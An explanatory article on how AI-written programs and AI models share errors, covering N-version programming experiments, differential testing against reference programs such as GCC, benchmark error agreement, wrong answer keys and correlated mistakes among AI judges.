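Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures were concentrated in two of these. To check the fit, a program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points. The main cause of the failures was that many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

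The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) fit in a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0), because the first two are on its edge and the third is 2 from its centre. The circle through all three points has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. If the permitted radius is 4.5, the points fit, but a faulty program that uses the larger circle reports that they don't.

The mistake has no effect if every angle of the triangle is 90 degrees or less, because the two circles are then the same. If one angle is over 90 degrees, the mistake matters only when the permitted radius falls between the radii of the two circles, here 4 and 5. Such inputs are rare, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it. A program that fails 419 tests in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random ones.

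Using a different language or a different vendor's agent did not reliably prevent programs from failing together. In 121 pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests. The programs came from different agents in 87 of those pairs and were in different languages in 81.

None of Codex's 11 admitted programs failed any test, while every other agent produced at least one program that did. Comparing a Codex program with any of the 18 would therefore have exposed the fault. But in a vote between one Codex program and two of the 18, the two would have outvoted the Codex program.

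A less common problem came from the specification, which doesn't make clear whether a program should measure an angle directly or through the angle that completes the full turn. The two methods can give different results at limited precision, much as the cosines did in 1986. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the oracle used the other. The resulting disagreements count as failures, although the specification arguably allows both methods.

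### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

However, the mean combines groups that never failed with groups that gained nothing on the 419 tests:

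| Group of three | Number of groups | Tests failed by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Contains at least two of the 18 programs | 5,406 | 419 |
| Contains both programs from the other pair | 46 | 10 |
| Any other group | 11,844 | 0 |

The worst groups failed 419 tests because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the group's members make. Voting reduced the chance of such a failure only slightly, since a random group has a 31.3 per cent chance of containing two or more of the 18, compared with a 37.5 per cent chance that a random program is one of them.

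Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program, which failed 10,050 tests that no other program failed. Without that program, voting would have reduced the mean number of failures only from 173 to 123.

The same calculations as for the students' programs give this comparison:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a million that an average program fails | 702 | 387 |
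| Chance that a second program fails a test that the first has failed | 1.8% | 15% |
| Tests in a million that an average majority of three fails | 37 | 131 |
| Failing tests that a comparison of two programs could miss | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Failing tests that a comparison of three programs could miss | 0.05% | 2.0% |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but a vote among three of them was less reliable. These results come from one specification and one attempt per combination of agent, model and language, so another run could give quite different numbers. The students also may not represent human programmers well, because later experiments with people had much lower error rates, according to The Shape of Code.

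### Mixing models, languages and prompts

A larger study suggests that the overlap isn't peculiar to the missile problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems from programming contests. They used five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompts, which asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, which made about 200,000 in total. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard, and discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed three basic tests.

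To measure overlap, they compared programs in pairs. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, the expected number of shared failures under independence is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72 per cent did.

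They then measured how much this reduced the benefit of majority voting. Their measure, *redundancy effectiveness*, is the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. A program, or a group that votes, counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test.

Suppose that three programs each fail one test out of 20, so none of them is correct. Under independence, the majority would pass any given test with probability

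0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275.

The majority vote would pass all 20 tests with probability 0.99275²⁰, or about 0.86, so voting should give about 86 correct results in 100 such groups. If it gives only 37 because the three programs often fail on the same test, its effectiveness is 37/86, or 0.43.

That was the actual figure for votes among three programs, and for five it was 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The benefit depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

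| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for more programs was therefore a poor substitute for using another model, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Some pairs of models did better than others. Voting among programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. With one pair of weak models, voting among five programs made the results worse.

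No mixture was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Codex also did better than an average group of three in the missile experiment. These results are a serious objection to voting at run time but a weaker one to differential testing, where a less reliable program can still prompt someone to investigate by disagreeing with the others. A developer also needs tests with known answers to identify the best model.

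The study did not include the strongest models available, which may make different mistakes. Its baseline for independent failures also assumes that every test is equally difficult, although the researchers partly allow for differences in difficulty by analysing edge cases separately. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such differences are enough to make separately written programs fail together, so low effectiveness doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same data.

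### Do the wrong outputs match?

Both studies calculate their voting results from which tests each program passed or failed, without checking whether the wrong outputs were the same. Differential testing misses a coincident failure only when the wrong outputs are the same.

In the missile experiment, programs with the circle mistake probably gave matching outputs. Whether three points fit inside a circle is a yes-or-no question, so any two wrong answers match. The other output values follow from the fifteen conditions by fixed rules, so if two programs are wrong about the same condition and right about the rest, all 241 values should match. The faulty Rust programs failed on only two of the circle conditions, so their outputs could differ only if they got different ones wrong.

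If the outputs did match, a tester who compared three of the 48 programs at random would see the following on the 419 tests:

| Programs in the group with the common failures | Share of groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | Agreement on the right output |
| 1 | 45% | A discrepancy, and the vote identifies the faulty program |
| 2 | 27% | A discrepancy, but the vote blames the correct program |
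| 3 | 5% | Agreement on the wrong output |

Coincident failures in other programs may be easier to detect. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs from 15 of their problems. In one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs. A tester can detect a timeout without comparing programs. In a second problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Because the programs failed on different tests, comparing them would have revealed many of the errors.

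Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They had 16 models each write ten Python programs for every task in HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming exercises. They ran the programs on 1,000 inputs per task and compared the outputs of randomly chosen pairs.

When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the probability that they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. A model's error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which its programs disagree with each other. But a low rate of disagreement doesn't imply a low error rate, because a model that makes the same mistake every time writes programs that agree with each other.

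When a model made errors on a task, the comparison revealed a disagreement 66 per cent of the time on HumanEval and 69 per cent on MBPP. On the remaining third of such tasks, the sampled outputs always matched even though some were wrong. Comparing more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, comparing two programs revealed errors on a third of the tasks where the model made them, comparing ten did so on 70 per cent, and comparing 50 on 82 per cent. Making the model's choices more random also helped.

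One third probably overestimates how often all ten programs were wrong in the same way, because comparing random pairs can miss a rare disagreement. Some task descriptions are also ambiguous, so an output counted as wrong may reflect a reasonable reading. Even so, ten programs from one model provide far fewer than ten independent checks.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often incorrect formal specifications agree. A formal specification states in logic what a program should do. They had a model generate up to 30 specifications for each task. Two incorrect specifications for the same task were equivalent 25 per cent of the time on an extended version of HumanEval and 10 per cent of the time on LiveCodeBench, a harder collection. Equivalence is a stricter test than matching on one input, because equivalent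 specifications must accept the same outputs for every input.

One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Only five of the 30 specifications were correct. Eight wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position existed. This was the most common answer, so checking code against it would accept a program that wrongly returns −1.

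Dai and colleagues reduced error agreement by making the model write each specification in two artificial languages whose structures didn't correspond. The rate fell from 25 to 22 per cent on the first collection and from 10 to 6 per cent on the second. Specifications that matched across the two languages were more reliable, but on the first collection the method accepted one for only 30 per cent of tasks, compared with 73 per cent when the researchers took the most common answer.

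### Five versions of a drawing program

Comparing AI-written programs can find bugs even when nobody expects the programs to be independent. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes a drawing application that one developer built in five versions with Anthropic's Claude, in roughly 120 to 160 hours. Four are native applications in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth runs in a browser. All five follow one 23,000-line specification, which they read at startup to build their menus, panels and dialogs.

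Hickey concedes that the versions are not independent, because they share this specification and the habits the AI acquired in training. The code that reads the specification began in Python, and Hickey reused or translated it for the other languages. New features also usually passed from one version to the next in a fixed order.

The comparison nevertheless exposed several gaps in the specification. One involved a colour model that mixes cyan, magenta, yellow and black, in which 100 per cent black produces black whatever the other three values are. Three of the four native versions reset those values to zero at that point, so a user who then reduced the black could not get the original colour back. Hickey decided that the fourth version, which kept the values, was right and changed the specification to match. A majority vote would have marked that version as faulty.

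Hickey says the second version reveals most gaps in a specification, the third reveals a few more, and later ones add little. But this applies only to gaps that the versions filled differently. Hickey also observes that when a specification has several reasonable readings, the AI picks one without mentioning the others. If it picks the same wrong reading in all five versions, comparing them won't reveal the error, and a sixth version by the same AI may well repeat it.

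### Using an older program as the oracle

Developers can instead compare AI-written code with an established program written by people. This works well when an AI translates existing software, because the original shows what the translation should do. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) applies this method to eleven systems that translate C into Rust. All eleven had released defective translations, 86 of which had passed the systems' own checks. However, if the original has a bug and the translation copies it, the comparison misses the bug because both programs behave the same way.

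The same problem can arise when an AI writes a new program to replace an old one. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

The kernel was hard to debug because all 16 copies kept hitting the same error. Carlini therefore used GCC as a reference, assumed to be correct. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were fine. If it didn't, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

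This method checks whether the kernel works, not whether the two compilers produce equivalent code. If GCC miscompiled a file badly enough to break the kernel, every mixture that used GCC for that file would fail, and the search would wrongly attribute the failures to the files from Claude's compiler. This is unlikely, because people would soon notice a GCC bug that stopped Linux from working. A GCC bug that left the kernel working wouldn't affect the test, so the test couldn't show whether Claude's compiler had the same bug.

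Comparing the two compilers' outputs directly carries a different risk. The pointer program wrongly printed `a=0 x=0` when compiled with GCC 7 or Clang 5. A new compiler that made it print `a=0 x=15` would have been correct but looked faulty, and an AI told to remove the difference might have copied the bug. Adding Clang as a second reference would have made this mistake more likely, because both established compilers would have given the same wrong output.

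It is hard to say how independent Claude's compiler is from GCC. Claude had no internet access during the project, but it may still have learned from other compilers in training. Regehr (2026) points out that the training data of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contain many C compilers, and the same is probably true of Claude's. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, as saying that Claude's compiler looks like "a competent textbook implementation". Claude's compiler also calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, so comparing the two compilers on that code would compare GCC with itself.

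The known bugs in Claude's compiler were nevertheless easy to expose. In an early test that Regehr cites, it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, another generator from his group. Most of the bugs he later found were basic errors in implementing C, such as confusing signed and unsigned numbers. One bug could break the rule about converting small integers to `int` before comparing them, which Ubuntu's GCC had also broken with `x > y` in 2008. The bugs in established compilers are mostly in their optimisers, so comparing those compilers with Claude's should reveal many differences.

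Regehr asked Codex to fix each bug, giving it a short test program and using GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator revealed no more wrong-code bugs. The YARPGen result is the stronger evidence against shared bugs because YARPGen computes each program's expected output itself. It could therefore reveal a mistake shared by GCC, LLVM and Claude's compiler, provided its own calculation was right. Both generators cover only part of C, and Regehr expects more bugs remain in the rest.

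## What does agreement between AI models show?

AI models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent answers, but it is hard to say how much weaker. Flaws in a question can lead unrelated models to the same wrong answer, and nobody has shown how much of the remaining agreement on wrong answers comes from common training data or methods.

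This overlap is easier to measure in AI models than in most software. Many models have answered the same *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. The key is an oracle from outside the comparison, so researchers can calculate error agreement from the questions that two models both miss.

### Error agreement on multiple-choice questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and where most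 questions had ten options, pairs of models agreed on 42 per cent of their joint errors, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate what makes two models more alike. Their results imply these rates of error agreement:

| Pair of models | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Same company, average accuracy | 0.62 | 0.46 |
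| Same company and architecture, average accuracy | Not estimated | 0.54 |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 0.74 | 0.45 |

On HELM, accuracy affected agreement between models much more than having the same developer did, but on HuggingFace, a common developer and architecture mattered more than accuracy. HELM includes many commercial models whose architecture isn't public, so its figures may understate the effect of common ancestry.

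Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement *c*ₒ with the agreement *c*ₑ expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

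For example, suppose two models are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on the right answer 49 per cent of the time and on the same wrong answer 3 per cent of the time, so *c*ₑ is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 per cent of the questions, κ is 0.5. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers.

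Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right.

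The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. The 15 models' average accuracy was about 0.75, so if they had failed independently, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. These models clearly failed together. The 87 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it has no chance baseline. If it means the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models picking wrong options at random would score 67 per cent.

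### Attractive wrong options

The one-in-three baseline for HELM assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Suppose that 75 per cent of the models that miss a question choose one particular wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models with no common ancestry that both miss the question would then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 0.59, which is almost exactly the HELM figure.

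Shared errors mislead a tester who trusts agreement, whatever their cause. But the cause matters for reducing them, because replacing one model with a less closely related one won't help if even unrelated models tend to choose the same wrong option.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one was wrong. They used other models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong options were.

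Their baseline multiplies the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the chance that two wrong answers match. They calculated the first from the two models' error rates and took the second from the other 36 models. If two models each have a 40 per cent error rate, both are wrong in 0.16/0.64, or 25 per cent, of the cases where at least one is. If half of all pairs of wrong answers match, the baseline is 12.5 per cent. An observed rate of 25 per cent would give a chance-corrected rate of (0.25 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or 0.14.

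Tieman and Markou also measured how differently the models write. They compressed the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They adjusted for how often each byte occurred, so that the measure reflected the order of the text. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 for the least different pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When pairs were compared by differences in meaning instead, the rates were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

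This suggests that a tester could choose models with less overlap by comparing their writing, without knowing how developers trained them. But the study is observational, and the relationship was modest. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.22, and it was statistically clear on only four of the ten benchmarks.

Even the most different pairs shared more errors than the baseline predicts, but this could be because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each miss 80 per cent of the questions in the same half of a benchmark and none in the other half, and are otherwise independent. Each has an overall error rate of 40 per cent, as before, but both are wrong on two-thirds of the questions that at least one of them misses. If half of their joint wrong answers match, the chance-corrected rate is 0.24, which is higher than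 the 0.167 for the least different pairs. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software.

Models also share errors on open-ended questions, where attractive answer options can't be the cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions. They measured each error in powers of ten, so answering 1,000 when the true value was 100 counted as an error of 1. After they limited the influence of extreme questions, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but the correlations were still 0.60 to 0.69 after they removed this tendency.

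### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will seem to make the same mistake. This distorts the results most for accurate models, because they make few real mistakes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions and the answer key is wrong for 20. Assume that every model answers those 20 correctly, and picks among the wrong options at random when it misses any of the others. If two weak models both miss the same 200 of the other questions, they will give the same answer on about 67 of them and on the 20 with wrong keys, which is 39 per cent of the 220 questions both are marked wrong on. If two strong models both miss the same 20 of the others, they will match on about 7 of them and on the 20 with wrong keys, or 67 per cent of 40. Wrong keys alone can therefore make accurate models look more alike in their errors.

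This may explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found. HELM's questions come from the MMLU benchmark, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites evidence that MMLU contains enough wrong answer keys to change how models rank. The effect is probably smaller in the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because they chose benchmarks on which models still made many real mistakes.

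Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys in seven other benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. On a hard question, stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones, so a key that they match less often may be wrong. GPT-5.4 judged the keys to be wrong for about 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious questions, based on arguments from several strong models for and against each key.

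However, the same pattern appears when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel flagged six questions of this kind in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions checked by experts. They warn that no one can tell this case from a wrong answer key using the models' answers alone. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other models, so its verdicts aren't independent confirmation.

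Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, faced the same ambiguity in three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. The researchers treat these questions only as candidates for human review, because the models often agreed when wrong. When two models missed the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 per cent after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

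Wrong answer keys don't explain most of the overlap in the numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of their questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent.

### Letter preferences, seeds and prompts

Some models favour a particular answer letter, which can make them seem to know or lack the same facts. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together more than overall skill and question difficulty would predict. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions four times each, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared once at every letter.

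The largest such pattern was tied to which letter was correct, not to the content of the question. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A 81 per cent of the time when the options were in their original order. The model therefore appeared accurate on questions where A was correct.

Ali then counted a question as right only if a model got it right in all four positions. A small excess remained, at the edge of statistical significance. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

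Repeated answers from a single model can also fail together because of how researchers run the test. Ali detected no groups of questions that failed together in 12 sets of answers where each answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. In one case, the model copied the answer letters from the examples.

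These results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right. Two models might both miss a question no more often than their skill predicts, yet choose the same wrong option whenever they do.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether models choose the same wrong option more often than expected from each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about five would be expected. Letter preferences therefore don't explain all of the overlap, but the sample is small. With Claude Opus 4.7 in place of Sonnet, the excess was not statistically significant.

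The studies control for different things:

| Study | What it controls for | What could still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy | Attractive options, letter preferences, wrong keys |
| Goel and colleagues | Accuracy, having the same developer | Attractive options, letter preferences, wrong keys |
| Tieman and Markou | Accuracy, options that attract most models | Differences in difficulty, undisclosed ancestry |
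| Manrique and colleagues | Poor questions, through expert review | Chance agreement, attractive options |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Answer options, suspected wrong keys | Other features of the questions |
| Ali | Skill, difficulty, letter preferences | Wrong keys, problems reading the models' replies |
| Ding | Letter preferences | Attractive options, wrong keys |

### Do the causes of shared bugs apply to models?

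Each of the main causes of shared bugs in software has a plausible counterpart in AI models, but the evidence is uneven:

| Cause in software | Counterpart in AI models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed specification | Task instructions, labelling rules and benchmark keys | Shared prompts cause common failures within one model, but the evidence across models is only suggestive |
| Shared code | Base models, distillation and training data | Related models often make more similar errors, but these studies don't isolate distillation or training data |
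| Shared tests | Common benchmarks | Wrong keys spread between benchmarks, but these studies don't show that this gives many models the same errors |

A contradictory task can affect every model that attempts it. In one benchmark question that Land and Bikel examined, the model must write a Rust function that returns `None` when there is no answer, but the function is declared to return an integer, which can't be `None`.

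Models may also interpret ambiguous labelling rules in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled 100 items from maths tutoring conversations according to what the student was struggling with. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote among the models did no better, at 0.57. This pattern suggests a shared misreading, but the rules may also have allowed more than one reading, since the two human raters agreed with each other at only about 0.59 before they settled their differences. Clarifying the rules and measuring agreement again could help to separate these explanations.

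A model built from another model is the clearest counterpart of copied code. On HELM, a version of Llama 3.2 that can read images and the text-only Llama 3.1 gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, probably because one builds on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on more than 99.8 per cent, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A tester who relied on company names would have counted these two as independent.

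Studies don't always find that related models agree more than unrelated ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the correlation within model families from the correlation across families. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they also counted agreement on right answers, which makes any two accurate models look alike.

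*Distillation*, training one model on another's outputs, could spread mistakes between companies' models. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce this problem, but a developer can also train a model on a competitor's outputs. None of these studies directly tested the effect of common training data by comparing otherwise similar models trained on the same and on different data.

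Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found that errors in earlier benchmarks, including the maths problem set GSM8K, reappeared in later ones. A wrong answer that appears in two benchmarks may therefore seem independently confirmed when it was copied from one to the other.

A model can also learn to match a benchmark's wrong labels. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78 per cent of the suspected wrong labels, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, but those data aren't public. The finding concerns only one model, so it doesn't show that shared benchmarks give many models the same errors.

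### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, with the grading model as the reference. If both models make the same mistake, the grading model marks the wrong answer as correct.

Suppose one AI model judges another by counting an answer as correct when it matches the judge's own. Out of 100 questions, the judge answers 80 correctly and the other model 60, with 55 in common, so both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 5 of those 15, the judge gives the model 55 + 5 = 60, which happens to be the correct score. If they give the same wrong answer on 9, or 60 per cent, as HELM models do on average, the judge gives it 64. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

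Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41. Every judge favoured models whose mistakes were similar to its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

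Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

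9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent.

In Kohli's study, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers differed from the human majority. At least one judge was wrong on 710 pairs, so a person who investigated every disagreement would have missed only those 29, or 4 per cent. The judges' vote was wrong on 280 pairs. As with AI-written programs, shared errors did much more harm to voting than to a comparison in which people investigate the disagreements. Investigating every disagreement, though, would have meant examining 681 pairs.

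### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Many questions put to AI models have no specification that settles the answer. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which the 100 people disagreed. A judge that gives the same answer as a large minority of them isn't wrong in the way a compiler is if it returns 1 for `x > y`. Csmith's designers could use the C standard to avoid programs with several permitted results, but no comparable document lists the ordinary questions that have several acceptable answers.

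Even expert-written questions can lack a clear answer. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, Manrique and colleagues identified one that depended on a disputed legal doctrine and two that required a document the models didn't have. Another included the option "thirty percent (10%)". If models all fail such questions, that is only weak evidence that they share a misconception.

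AI models also share far more of their origins than GCC and LLVM do. Many language models have similar architectures and were trained in similar ways on overlapping text, and some were trained on other models' outputs. Developers often keep these details private, so a tester can't trace a model's origins as reliably as those of open-source software.

It is also harder to find out why models make the same mistake. Researchers could read the code of four certificate libraries and see that each lacked the same check, but nobody can routinely trace a model's wrong answer to a particular part of its training. A model may also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a single comparison can miss an error that the models usually share, or find one that they rarely share.

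Models disagree often enough for comparison to be useful, despite their common origins. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even pairs of models that scored over 60 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, gave different answers to 16 to 38 per cent of the questions.

### What a careful comparison would report

A careful comparison would begin with each model's developer, base model, any known distillation and whatever is public about its training data. Closely related models should count as one vote, as should Ethereum clients that use the same library. If a model's origins are unknown, the report should state that instead of treating different company names as evidence of independence.

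It would then give the error agreement on questions with known answers, preferably from the same kind of task. It would include the number of joint errors, because 10 matches out of 14 is much weaker evidence than 1,000 out of 1,400. It would also include a baseline that accounts for tempting wrong options and differences in difficulty. For multiple-choice questions, the tester should rotate the options. The tester should also use a separate random seed for each repeated answer, and a person should check the answer key wherever most models disagree with it.

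Finally, people should check a random sample of the answers on which every model agreed against a source that is not an AI model. If they find no errors in *n* answers, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the error rate. Such checks are more practical for AI models than for most software, because unanimous errors can be common enough to appear in a small sample. In Kohli's experiment, 29 of the 319 unanimous answers differed from the human majority, so a random sample of 30 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.
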